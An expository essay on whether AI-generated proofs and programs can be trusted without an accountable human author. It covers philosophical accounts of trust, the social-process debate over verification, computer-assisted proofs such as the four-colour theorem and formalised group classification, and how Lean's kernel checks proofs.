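# Whether software and proofs made by machines can be trusted when no author answers for them

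## What it means to trust a proof or a program

AI systems now write mathematical proofs and computer programs that no person has read in full. The proof may be a file of code that establishes a theorem, and the program may run a bank's payment service or a hospital's booking system. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the prime numbers. He made it with the AI system Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of code, with no readable paper. Anyone who builds on such a file does so without having followed the proof, and may not find anyone else who has.

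Readers used to trust a proof or program partly because of who wrote it. Every year people claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, and they are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026) remarks in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, so mathematicians rely partly on the author's name to choose what to read. Anyone can post a paper that claims to settle Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes). Mathematicians will probably ignore it unless the person posting it is well known, according to ThatsMaths' *De Branges's Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021). Programmers similarly choose some free software because of who maintains it.

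An *artifact* is a finished proof or piece of software, considered apart from whoever or whatever made it. An *accountable author* is an identifiable person who can explain the artifact, correct it and be penalised if it is bad. *Warrant* means good grounds for relying on something, and people can feel very confident without having any. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, distinguish the two by asking when reliance on an AI system's output is "epistemically warranted rather than behaviourally induced". Two people may accept the same correct answer, one because of the evidence and the other because of its fluent, assured prose. A study that only counts how often users accept right answers and reject wrong ones cannot distinguish between them. Karnatak and colleagues also require that users be able to inspect and contest an output, which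 would count against any artifact too long to read. Someone who thinks a computer check is enough would reject that requirement, at least for proofs.

Trust can be warranted and still end badly. A driver has good grounds for crossing a bridge that engineers passed last month, even if the bridge then falls. Someone who ignores a warning sign may get across safely, but only by luck.

### Reliance and trust

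*Reliance* is acting on the expectation that something will work. Most philosophers who write about *trust* think it involves something more, though they disagree about what. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), says it is good will. She imagines a shop where someone has poisoned the food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to buy food, so they still rely on the shop, expecting the new guards to frighten off poisoners and the owner to protect his profits. But they no longer trust it, because they aren't counting on anyone to care whether they come to harm. Her other example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down.

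On Katherine Hawley's account, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, trust requires the other party to have made a commitment, rather than to have a particular motive. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and you eat what he leaves. You rely on him, but you have no complaint if he brings less one day. If the two of you regularly eat together, and he has told you his plans for tomorrow's meal and heard you say how much you look forward to it, you may reasonably feel betrayed when he brings nothing. Hawley's account suits proofs and programs better than Baier's because a reader seldom knows whether a mathematician wishes her well, and hardly needs to, whereas publishing a theorem under one's own name looks very much like a commitment that it is true.

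A file cannot make commitments. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her phrase leaves open whether an AI system could ever qualify. Jones counted firms and government bodies as having wills, while Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023) replies to Hawley's doubt in *Trusting groups*. The disagreement matters in practice because the only name on a machine-written program may be a company's.

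Philosophers disagree about whether objects can be trusted. Tallant argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* that people really do trust a ladder to hold their weight, and he takes this to be a problem for the usual accounts of trust. Paul Faulkner distinguishes two senses of the word. Predictive trust is reliance plus a belief that things will go well. In affective trust, we also think the other person ought to come through and will do so for that reason. This dispute is partly about words. In either vocabulary, whether an artifact will work is a separate question from whether anybody has promised that it will, and the answers can differ.

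Close checking even seems to replace trust. If you ask a friend to drive straight home and then follow her car all the way, you are no longer trusting her. Similarly, a reader who checks every step of a proof by computer has a reason to rely on the proof without having to trust its author.

### Depending on people one cannot check

John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that most of what educated people believe already rests on work they have not examined. He begins with a case in which A has evidence for some claim p and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B has never carried out the inquiry, could not carry it out, cannot judge A's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it.

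B's reasons are evidence about A. They are not evidence for p, because the case for p is no stronger after B learns about A. B can try to check A by asking another expert, C, but that only makes the chain longer, and the chain is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence for p.

Hardwig's main argument for accepting that B is rational is that the alternative is absurd. In any complex culture people collectively know far more than one person could learn, so if rational belief required personal evidence, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members would be. He also says that a layperson who insists on making up her own mind will usually end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers. He grants that a layperson who defers will sometimes trust a fraud, and that she may have to suspend judgement when the experts disagree.

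Specialists are in the same position for most of their own subject. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single person could have done the work. Hardwig concludes that either someone can know a thing "vicariously", without holding the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no member does, and he leaves readers to choose the conclusion they find more acceptable.

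Even in mathematics, where anyone with enough training can in principle go through a proof, researchers use one another's theorems without checking the details. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* examines this practice alongside refereeing. *Why do we believe theorems?* (2014) points out that a mathematician often has no access to the proof of a result and must form a belief about it anyway.

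Hardwig shows that dependence is not irrational in itself, but he does not show that any given source deserves it. His argument becomes awkward when A is a machine, because the chain was supposed to end with someone who has the evidence, and it is unclear whether an AI system counts as someone or has evidence in the relevant sense. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from Hardwig's point about dependence in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, and side with philosophers for whom this hardly matters. On this view, a system can give justified outputs without understanding the truth or intending anything, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. That is a coherent reply, but it changes what B has to find out. Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse an expert's word on personal grounds, such as that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues.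 People have much more practice spotting such things in each other than in machines.

### What an accountable author does

An author does at least three jobs for the people who rely on a proof or program, and these are worth separating because each supports that reliance in a different way.

One job of an author is to explain the work and repair it. A reader who gets stuck at a step can write and ask, and the author either fills the gap or discovers that she can't. When a program fails, somebody who knows how it fits together can find the fault without breaking something else. This job depends on understanding the work, and very little on the author's honesty or her standing in the field.

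An author can also show care by putting her reputation at risk, which gives readers some reason to trust her work before they read it. A mathematician with a good name has something to lose from publishing a false theorem, so readers can infer that she has probably checked it. That inference is weaker if she would lose nothing by an error, or if she publishes so much that she could not have checked it all.

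Authors may also lose a job or a contract, or have to pay compensation, when an artifact turns out to be bad. These penalties can encourage care in advance and, unlike reputation, give the injured party somebody to claim from. They add nothing to the evidence that a finished proof is correct.

In most human work one person does all of these jobs, so they are easy to mistake for one. In the physics paper that Hardwig describes, many people did only some of them. All 99 authors put their names to the paper and would have been embarrassed if it was wrong, yet many of them would not have known how a given number in it was reached. A few people who had worked most closely on the data wrote the draft and understood it best.

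### Three situations that look alike

People say that a machine-made artifact "has no author" in several different circumstances, and different jobs go undone in each.

A person may be able to explain a proof or program that no person wrote. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, described a result in number theory that Claude had found and written up as a paper. Two of the company's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work to understand it.

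In other cases a person directed the work but cannot explain the result. Alpöge guided Claude for months to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and afterwards wrote that he could not produce anything readable, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. His name and reputation are still attached to the proof. The amount of direction a person gives varies enormously. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, and Torres relays the observation that most of them came from a single prompt. A person who only types one request has done very little that could count as authorship. Outsiders can sometimes supply the explanation that a proof lacks. Phillip Engel, of the University of Illinois in Chicago, wrote a note that streamlines and clarifies the arguments of an earlier proof by Alpöge, according to Quanta Magazine.

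Some programs and proofs have an unknown author. Someone released the Bitcoin software in 2009 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, answered other programmers' questions about it for about two years, and then fell silent. Nakamoto plainly understood the code and could repair it, but users had no one to sue and no one with an existing reputation at risk. An obscure author is a different case. A stranger who posts a proof of Goldbach's conjecture under her real name has little reputation to lose, but she can still explain the proof and take the blame for it.

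### The means of checking

When the author is missing or cannot help, people examine the artifact itself. For proofs, the newest way to do this begins with a *formal statement*, a theorem written in a language precise enough for a computer to check a proof of it. The statement has to define every term exactly, including details that ordinary mathematical prose leaves to the reader's judgment. Writing one takes skill, and so far people have done much of this work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), for example, describes a project that produced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so that statement has identifiable authors even if a proof of it does not.

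A *proof assistant* is software in which a person or an AI system writes such statements and their proofs, and which checks the proofs step by step. Its *kernel* is the small part that accepts or rejects each step. Lean is the proof assistant that features most in recent events, and Mathlib is its large shared library of definitions and theorems. In November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted four questions, which Torres lists. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process it without an error? Does it prove the theorem it is supposed to prove? And does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

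A program is not true or false in the way a theorem is, so it has to be judged against a *specification*, a precise description of what it is supposed to do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output contains the same items as the input, arranged from smallest to largest. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. For example, given 3, 1, 2, the sorting program should return 1, 2, 3. Passing a test shows that the program handled that input, but the programmer can only hope that it handles untested inputs as well. In a *code review*, another programmer reads a change before it goes into use, looking for errors and for code that will be hard to maintain. Programmers can also go beyond tests and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and proof assistants can check these proofs too.

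None of these methods settles by itself what entitles anyone to rely on an artifact that no person has read, and people give four main answers. Some look to scrutiny by a community, and hold that competent people must be able to read the work, question it and pass on what they learn. De Toffoli and Duede take a similar view in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, which requires a proof to be shareable and intelligible. Others think a mechanical check is enough, because once a sound kernel has accepted a proof of the right statement, a human reader can add nothing about whether the theorem is true. A third group looks to the track record of an author, a tool or a method, and holds that a source that has almost always been right deserves reliance even if nobody can see how it works. A fourth insists that an identifiable person must agree to answer for the artifact before anyone uses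 it, even if it meets all the other standards.

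## The view that scrutiny by a community makes a proof believable

The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave the best-known defence of this view in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, which they wrote to dissuade their colleagues from proving programs correct. Their opponents hoped to make programming more like mathematics by supplying each program with a long formal derivation. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that mathematicians gain confidence in a proof by reading and discussing it with one another over years, not from formal derivations, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull to be read and discussed in this way. Some practitioners welcomed the paper. Pomerantz, a manager of business computing, wrote in a *Letter to the Editor* that it had explained to him why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his company's programs.

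### How mathematicians come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues begin with how often good mathematicians get proofs wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later. In 1945 Hans Rademacher thought he had settled the Riemann hypothesis, and *Time* magazine announced it. The paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish about 200,000 theorems a year. Their colleagues ignore most of them. Publication alone therefore cannot make a theorem secure.

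On their account, a proof is first of all a message. A mathematician who thinks she has found one looks for someone to tell. If her friends are unimpressed, she thinks again. If they find it plausible, she writes a draft and circulates it. She then submits a polished version to a journal, and if the referees find it convincing, it is published to a wider readership. Later, reviewers for publications that assess papers already in print examine it more slowly.

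Readers restate the proofs that survive this in their own terms, which produces new versions. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about square numbers and remainders, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. If somebody proves a more general theorem and people come to accept it, the original becomes more plausible too. Other mathematicians use the theorem as a step in their own proofs and find that it leads to no contradictions. It may also connect with other branches of mathematics. When Paul Cohen introduced a technique called forcing into set theory in 1964, hardly anyone understood it. Other researchers recast it in algebraic terms and tied it to ideas they already knew, and by the late 1970s graduate students were learning it routinely.

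The community treats the theorem as established only after all this. By then people believe that someone could in principle derive it formally, although almost no theorem has been derived that way.

Much of this explains why mathematicians feel confident without showing that their confidence is justified. Some of the stages clearly do justify it. A false theorem that many people use will probably contradict something sooner or later, and a second proof by a different route is unlikely to fail in the same place as the first. But De Millo and colleagues also say that mathematicians look first for simplicity, since nobody can study 200,000 candidates. Simplicity affects who reads a proof but not whether it is right. The paper itself mentions the many short, attractive and false proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate.

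One story that De Millo and colleagues tell is awkward for their view. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each group had every reason to find a mistake in the other's work, but neither could. The dispute progressed only when a third group independently produced another proof, which agreed with the Americans. De Millo and colleagues conclude that proofs full of calculation do not inspire much belief. The story also shows that motivated experts can read a wrong proof closely and miss the error.

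### Why proofs of programs stay outside

A formal proof that a program meets its specification, which the 1979 paper calls a verification, fails at the first stage of this scrutiny. Even a small program needs dozens of pages of long chains of simple substitutions, with no idea worth passing on, so nobody will explain the verification to a colleague. If people cannot read verifications, they cannot restate or generalise them either, so a programmer has to accept a verification on blind faith or not at all.

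De Millo and colleagues therefore compare a specification to a theorem and a program to the theorem's proof, whereas their opponents compared the program to the theorem and the verification to the proof. In the paper's comparison, a verification corresponds to the formal derivation that mathematicians imagine and never write down, so people should read and discuss the program instead.

In an earlier conference version of the paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis gave an example of what happens when a proof does not reach the people who need it. Jim Morris had put a fast text-search method, with a proof that it worked, into an editing program at Berkeley. Another programmer, who did not understand the method, later replaced it with a much slower one. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were more hopeful in the conference version than in the published article, and thought that social mechanisms might yet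 make verification more like real mathematics.

They also objected to the reliance on specifications. People begin with an informal idea of what they want a program to do, and somebody has to turn that idea into a formal specification. No formal proof can cover this step, because it starts from something informal. Comparing a program with its specification is a useful check only if people wrote the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers change it with the specification in front of them, or change the specification in response to the failure. Real specifications are also enormous. The payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 rates of pay.

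De Millo and colleagues took most seriously the reply that verification would scale up. Small algorithms already had proofs that people read and enjoyed. Large systems consist of small algorithms, so the proof of a large system would be the sum of many readable proofs, even if nobody read the whole. They accepted the claim about small algorithms but rejected the step to large systems. By one estimate they cite, more than half the code in a working system deals with user interfaces and error messages, which nobody can specify neatly. The specification of a billing system may change daily, while that of a sorting algorithm stays the same for decades. Altering one line can wreck a program, so a proof about one version may be useless for the next. Because verifying one program need not help with any other, programmers have no reason to read each other's verifications, and no community forms around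 them.

Finally, De Millo and colleagues imagined a machine that did the whole job of verification. A programmer feeds in a 300-line program and comes back hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He now knows that the program matches its specification, but not how it will behave in conditions the specification left out, and he may remove safeguards because he thinks it cannot fail. They thought no one was likely to build such a machine. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 850 times as long as the proof they imagined.

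### Replies from people who build checkers

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport wrote to the journal in 1979 that he did not believe a theorem's correctness should "be decided by a general election". In another letter, W. D. Maurer compared verifiers to compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions for a machine. People trust compilers without reading the instructions they produce, and Maurer hoped people would one day trust verifiers in the same way. He also granted that a proof of correctness has a formal part and an informal part, and that each is worthless without the other. He thus accepted the first objection about specifications but denied that it was fatal.

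Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote both letters and add that researchers had since verified compilers and parts of operating systems, which the 1979 paper had in effect declared impossible. Its argument from the length of formal proofs had also turned out weaker than it looked. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, and far more if it started from first principles. Asperti and colleagues point out that nobody needs to start there, because a checker can use any lemma it has already checked, just as a mathematician does. They add that in any logical system some short statements have only extremely long proofs, so people who insist on simple proofs will have to do without some truths.

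They do not reject the social process. Following the science writer Dana Mackenzie, they say that proofs since Euclid have had two purposes, to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. A computer can do the certifying and leave people to look for the explanation. This division avoids most of the 1979 objections, since a certificate does not have to be interesting. But when one text served both purposes, a reader who followed the explanation was also checking the certificate. Once the two are separated, a reader who follows the explanation may not be checking anything.

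Richard Lipton, one of the three authors, has returned to the argument several times. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) admits to mixed feelings about the paper but keeps two of its points: proofs should show why something is true, and the question of who proves that the specification is correct remains. He compares two results about packing spheres. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal balls, with so much computation that the referees could not check it thoroughly after three years, as Asperti and colleagues recount. Hales then set out to produce a formal proof. Maryna Viazovska solved the corresponding problem in eight dimensions with an argument that several people understood within days. Within a week she and four colleagues had adapted it to twenty-four dimensions.

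Viazovska's proof is clearly more useful to other mathematicians, but it doesn't follow that anyone has weaker grounds for believing the Kepler conjecture. In *Discussion About Proving—Again* (2022), Lipton reduced the case to two claims: that the correctness of real systems is terribly complex, and that the proof methods of mathematics do not suit huge, complex statements. He also asked whether there should be some middle ground. His position is much milder than saying an unreadable proof is worthless.

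### Understanding and sharing

William Thurston, a geometer who won the Fields Medal, gave the social view a different emphasis in 1994. He wrote that the job of mathematicians is to find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He observed that people new to computers may print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want it, because they wanted to understand something and the table doesn't help.

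The philosopher Silvia De Toffoli asks that a proof be shareable, meaning that people with suitable training can follow it. She uses the term "simil-proof" for an argument that looks like a proof and has no obvious errors, but may turn out to be fallacious. Such an argument can still justify belief. A mathematician who went carefully through Kempe's proof in 1885 would, on this approach, have had good grounds for believing the four-colour theorem. This has the odd but defensible consequence that a readable argument with a hidden flaw may justify belief in a way that a flawless file nobody can follow does not. People would need some other ground for believing the file's result, such as the fact that a reliable program has checked it.

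Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They call a proof formally correct if someone can translate it into a formal system, and say it has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes that proofs serve in mathematical practice.

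Their argument that correctness is not sufficient is close to Thurston's. A correct proof may establish something that teaches nobody anything, or establish something interesting in a form that no mathematician can understand. Either way, it adds nothing to what mathematicians do.

The other half is harder to argue, and they concede a lot along the way. They accept that an argument with a serious mistake may not deserve the name of proof. They also doubt that anyone could produce an accepted proof that fits no formal system whatever, because logicians would respond by inventing a system that it did fit. They rely on three narrower points:

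- No particular system is compulsory. Gerhard Gentzen's proof that ordinary arithmetic is consistent uses an assumption that goes beyond ordinary arithmetic, and mathematicians value it all the same.
- Mathematicians almost never settle a dispute about a new proof by formalising it.
- Mistaken proofs have sometimes done more for mathematics than correct ones. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* (1895) founded algebraic topology and was full of errors. A false claim of his about which three-dimensional shapes are spheres led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on that conjecture produced several Fields Medals.

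Poincaré's mistakes were fruitful, but nobody should have relied on the false claim. Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a mistaken proof justifies nothing by itself, and that justification ultimately requires an argument that is correct by mathematicians' standards, which they define as one that would survive indefinite scrutiny. This concession matters more than the thesis about epistemic value to a reader who only wants to know whether she can build on a theorem.

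### The standard view of proof

What philosophers call the standard view conflicts with all these writers' accounts. On this view, a good informal proof corresponds to a formal one. Jeremy Avigad holds that an informal claim is a theorem exactly when the same claim, written in a formal language, has a formal derivation. Readers of a proof may never think about derivations, but their judgement is reliable to the extent that it tracks whether one exists. Jody Azzouni says that an ordinary proof indicates a derivation, and that its role is to convince other mathematicians that there is one. He thinks this explains why mathematicians agree so widely about which proofs are correct, when people in most subjects agree about little.

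Critics have attacked the supposed link between informal and formal proofs. Fenner Tanswell points out that people can usually formalise an informal proof in many ways, so it is unclear which derivation the proof indicates. Avigad replies that this helps his case, since the claim that some derivation exists is more likely to be right if there are many. Weatherall and Wolfson think the standard view reverses the explanation. Good proofs fit formal systems because logicians designed those systems to capture reasoning that mathematicians already accepted. They argue that failing to fit a formal system doesn't make a proof wrong, just as Mercury's departure from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts is a problem for the theory.

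They may be right about where formal systems came from. Once a system exists, however, an argument's failure to fit it can be strong evidence of a gap, as Weatherall and Wolfson allow. Much of the dispute also disappears if the two sides are answering different questions. Avigad says what makes a proof correct, while De Millo and colleagues describe how people find out whether it is, and someone could accept both accounts. The two sides do disagree about a case that was hypothetical in 1979, where a formal derivation exists but nobody has read it. Avigad holds that the derivation is enough to justify the informal claim, while De Millo and colleagues hold that an unread verification has no value.

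### The four-colour theorem

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer. Their proof supposes that some map needs five colours and considers the smallest such map. It shows that this map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a fixed list, and that any such map containing one of these arrangements could be replaced by a smaller map that also needs five colours. This is a contradiction, so no map needs five colours. Yu and Jia (2025) say in *Truth Without Comprehension* that the list had 1,936 arrangements and took thousands of hours of computing to check. They also record worries from the time that the program might contain a bug and that a truth nobody could see for themselves might not mean much.

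In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. Mathematicians expect to be able to survey a proof, or go through all of it. Nobody could do so with the computer-assisted proof of this theorem, so accepting it meant accepting the result of something like an experiment. Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first they can follow his proofs, but later he announces results whose proofs are too long for them, and they start to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same logical form, although people may have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

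The later history of the four colour theorem does not fit the strongest version of the social view. Mathematicians accepted the theorem even though the computation was unreadable, and they went on working on it in much the way that De Millo and colleagues describe. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, which still needed a computer. Georges Gonthier later formalised the theorem in a proof assistant, which largely answered the worry about bugs. People could discuss and improve the plan of the proof, and rewrite the program, without reading the computation.

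Gonthier's work did not resolve the other worry, which was that people did not understand why the theorem was true. Thurston thought the controversy had always come from this worry and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

### A false step in the classification of finite simple groups

Tymoczko's demand that someone survey a proof is also hard to apply to some proofs made entirely by people. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Experts had read the parts, and the community relied on the whole. Mathematicians were uneasy about this, and a group of them was partway through rewriting the proof in 2015, as Thomas (2015) reports in *Rewriting the enormous theorem*.

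In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version that a computer had checked from end to end. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. In 2009 Asperti and colleagues quoted an estimate that formalising one page of a textbook takes a week's work. At that rate, one person would need nearly 290 years to formalise 15,000 pages.

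The translation exposed problems in the published articles. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong entries in tables and conditions that an author had forgotten to state. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that it had to resolve, or about one for every 440 pages. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that mathematicians use to show that the list is complete. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the 1986 proof depends on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves it another way.

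This partly supports the view that community scrutiny makes a proof believable. The classification and the main results leading to it were correct, after decades in which people had relied only on each other's reading. The agents also worked from the articles those people had written. Weatherall and Wolfson say they know of no central, widely credited result whose error took more than a century of active research to find, and forty years is within that limit.

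But a false assertion did survive for forty years in an important theorem, because several of the filters in the 1979 account test only a theorem's statement. People who use a theorem, generalise it or connect it to other subjects will run into trouble if it is false. If it is true and only its proof is bad, this work will never produce a contradiction. Only somebody who goes through the proof step by step can find that kind of flaw, and few people have a reason to do so for a technical paper deep inside a 15,000-page argument. De Millo and colleagues wrote that other mathematicians, not formal logic, correct mathematicians' errors. In this case a formalisation revealed the error, though group theorists then helped Axiom with its list of corrections.

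People who rely on the classification suffered no practical harm. The case gives more reason to trust the community's judgment of a famous theorem than any particular page of the proof.

### Whether AI systems could be among the readers

The 1979 argument against verification depends heavily on the claim that the proofs are too boring for anyone to read, so nobody would find their mistakes or learn from them. AI systems can read any number of tedious pages, and people have begun to use them for this. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) had one AI agent compare parts of Anthropic's formal proof with the papers behind it and report the differences. A second agent checked the report against both the proof and the papers and challenged apparent mismatches. The agents found intermediate results that were narrower than those in the papers or used other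 definitions, and Asher corrected some findings after the second pass. None of the differences he investigated turned out to be a mathematical error. The comparison was useful because a checked Lean proof need not follow the written argument it accompanies, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) stress in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

This resembles refereeing, but to give the kind of warrant that a community gives, AI readers would have to be independent of one another and of the system that wrote the proof. The two groups of topologists failed to find an error by exchanging proofs, and opinion shifted only after a third derivation. Ten copies of one model may all miss the same flaw, in which case their agreement is worth little more than a single reading. AI readers would also have to produce something other people can examine, such as a second proof, a generalisation or a counterexample,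 because a report that a proof looks right must itself be taken on trust.

De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as passing between mathematicians who want to hear it, and Weatherall and Wolfson insist that these mathematicians be people. They argue that text from an AI system contributes to mathematics only through what mathematicians do when they engage with it, even if nobody could tell it apart from a colleague's work. They would welcome a system that taught people its new theorems through textbooks, lectures and answers to questions. But if AI systems wrote proofs, refereed them and built on them with no people involved, Weatherall and Wolfson would not count the result as a contribution to mathematics.

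That is less convincing as a claim about when people can rely on a proof, though it may be right about what mathematics is for. The counterexamples to the 1986 assertion refute it whether a person or an agent thought of them. An engineer who needs a theorem to be true benefits from every competent search for errors, even if no person learns anything from it.

Human attention is running short. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 papers. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, and three of the others have since been retracted because of a sign error. AI readers could sort through a release like this first, but people would still have to decide which theorems they wanted to understand.

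As a compromise, Yu and Jia would require every machine-made proof to have at least one shortened version that a given reader has the resources to check and that stays close enough in meaning to the original. A mathematician might read a summary of the main contradiction and leave billions of small steps to a program. They admit that there is no agreed way to measure how much meaning a summary loses. Older giant proofs usually break up into lemmas and main ideas that people can retell, but Yu and Jia suspect that some machine-made proofs will not, which would leave part of mathematics beyond human understanding.

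## The view that a mechanical check is enough

People who think a mechanical check is enough believe that checking a proof is like checking a factorization. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97 by multiplying, whether the factors came from an expert or a liar. Finding the factors is harder, and for numbers with hundreds of digits it can take an enormous amount of computing, but the multiplication stays easy. Similarly, finding a proof may take a genius, or months of work by an AI system whose methods nobody understands. But once the proof is written out in full in a formal language, a computer can check each step against a short list of rules.

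The argument for this view is that a sound checker accepts a proof only if every step follows by rules that never lead from true statements to a false one. So if the axioms are true and the checker accepts the proof, the theorem is true. This holds whoever or whatever wrote the proof, so a reader has as much reason to believe a theorem proved by an anonymous program as one proved by a Fields Medallist. A critic has to reply that the checker may be faulty, or that the formal statement may differ from the theorem people had in mind.

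The *trusted base* of a check is everything that must work correctly for the check to mean what people take it to mean. Supporters of this view try to make it as small as possible. *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* (Recto, 2020) uses this idea to answer De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who had said that people could accept an unread verification only on blind faith. Someone buying a new house looks for the building inspector's signature without studying the checklist, so she has to trust one inspector instead of every builder on the site. In the same way, someone using a verified program has to trust that a small kernel works, instead of the whole program.

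The comparison is apt, except that a kernel can't be penalized for its mistakes. As Recto says, the inspector's signature carries weight because she could lose her certification for passing bad houses. People have to trust a kernel for other reasons, mainly that it is short enough to read and that anyone who doubts it can write another.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

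```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any two claims p and q, if "p and q" is true then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof. Every object in Lean has a type; for example, the number 3 has the type "natural number". Lean also treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out its type and compares that type with the statement.

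In this case the object is a function that turns any proof h of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The kernel proceeds as follows:

1. It supposes that h has the type "p and q".
2. By the definition of "and", the right half of h is then a proof of q, and the left half is a proof of p.
3. The rule `And.intro` takes a proof of one claim and a proof of another, and gives a proof of the two joined by "and", in the same order. Here it receives q and then p, so the result has the type "q and p".
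4. The whole function therefore has the type "if p and q, then q and p". This matches the first line, and the kernel accepts the proof.

If the author had put `h.left` before `h.right`, step 3 would have given "p and q" again, and the kernel would have rejected the proof because the types did not match. Longer proofs need more rules, but the kernel checks them the same way.

People usually build proof objects with tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof, rather than writing them by hand. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain how this works in Coq, an older proof assistant similar to Lean. The kernel checks whatever the tactics build, so a tactic can use any method, or call any outside software, without enlarging the trusted base. Likewise, an AI system that writes Lean proofs doesn't enlarge the trusted base,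 because a sound kernel will reject any proof in which the system makes a mistake.

Some proof assistants use a different design, which Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s with a system called LCF. Theorems are a protected kind of data that only the kernel's functions can create, though other code may call those functions in any order. HOL Light, which follows this design, has ten basic rules of inference and three axioms, and its kernel is a few hundred lines long, according to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Users also have to trust the programming language to enforce the protection. These systems save memory because they need not store proofs, but anyone who wants to repeat the check has to run all the searches again.

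Lean and Coq keep the finished proof object, so a separate program can recheck it. Recto mentions the de Bruijn criterion, a standard under which the proof language of such systems should be simple enough for people to understand the checker or write their own. A reader who distrusts one checker can then try another. Proof assistants of Milner's kind can get some of this benefit by recording their steps. Hales and colleagues exported the proof steps of their main theorem from HOL Light and replayed them in a second system, HOL Zero. Checking the recorded steps took about 40 minutes, compared with five hours for the original scripts.

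### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that stacked balls can fill at most about 74 per cent of the space. Hales announced his proof, written with Samuel Ferguson, in 1998. They showed that any counterexample would produce one of a finite list of networks, each recording which balls lie close together. Computer programs listed the networks and ruled them out one at a time.

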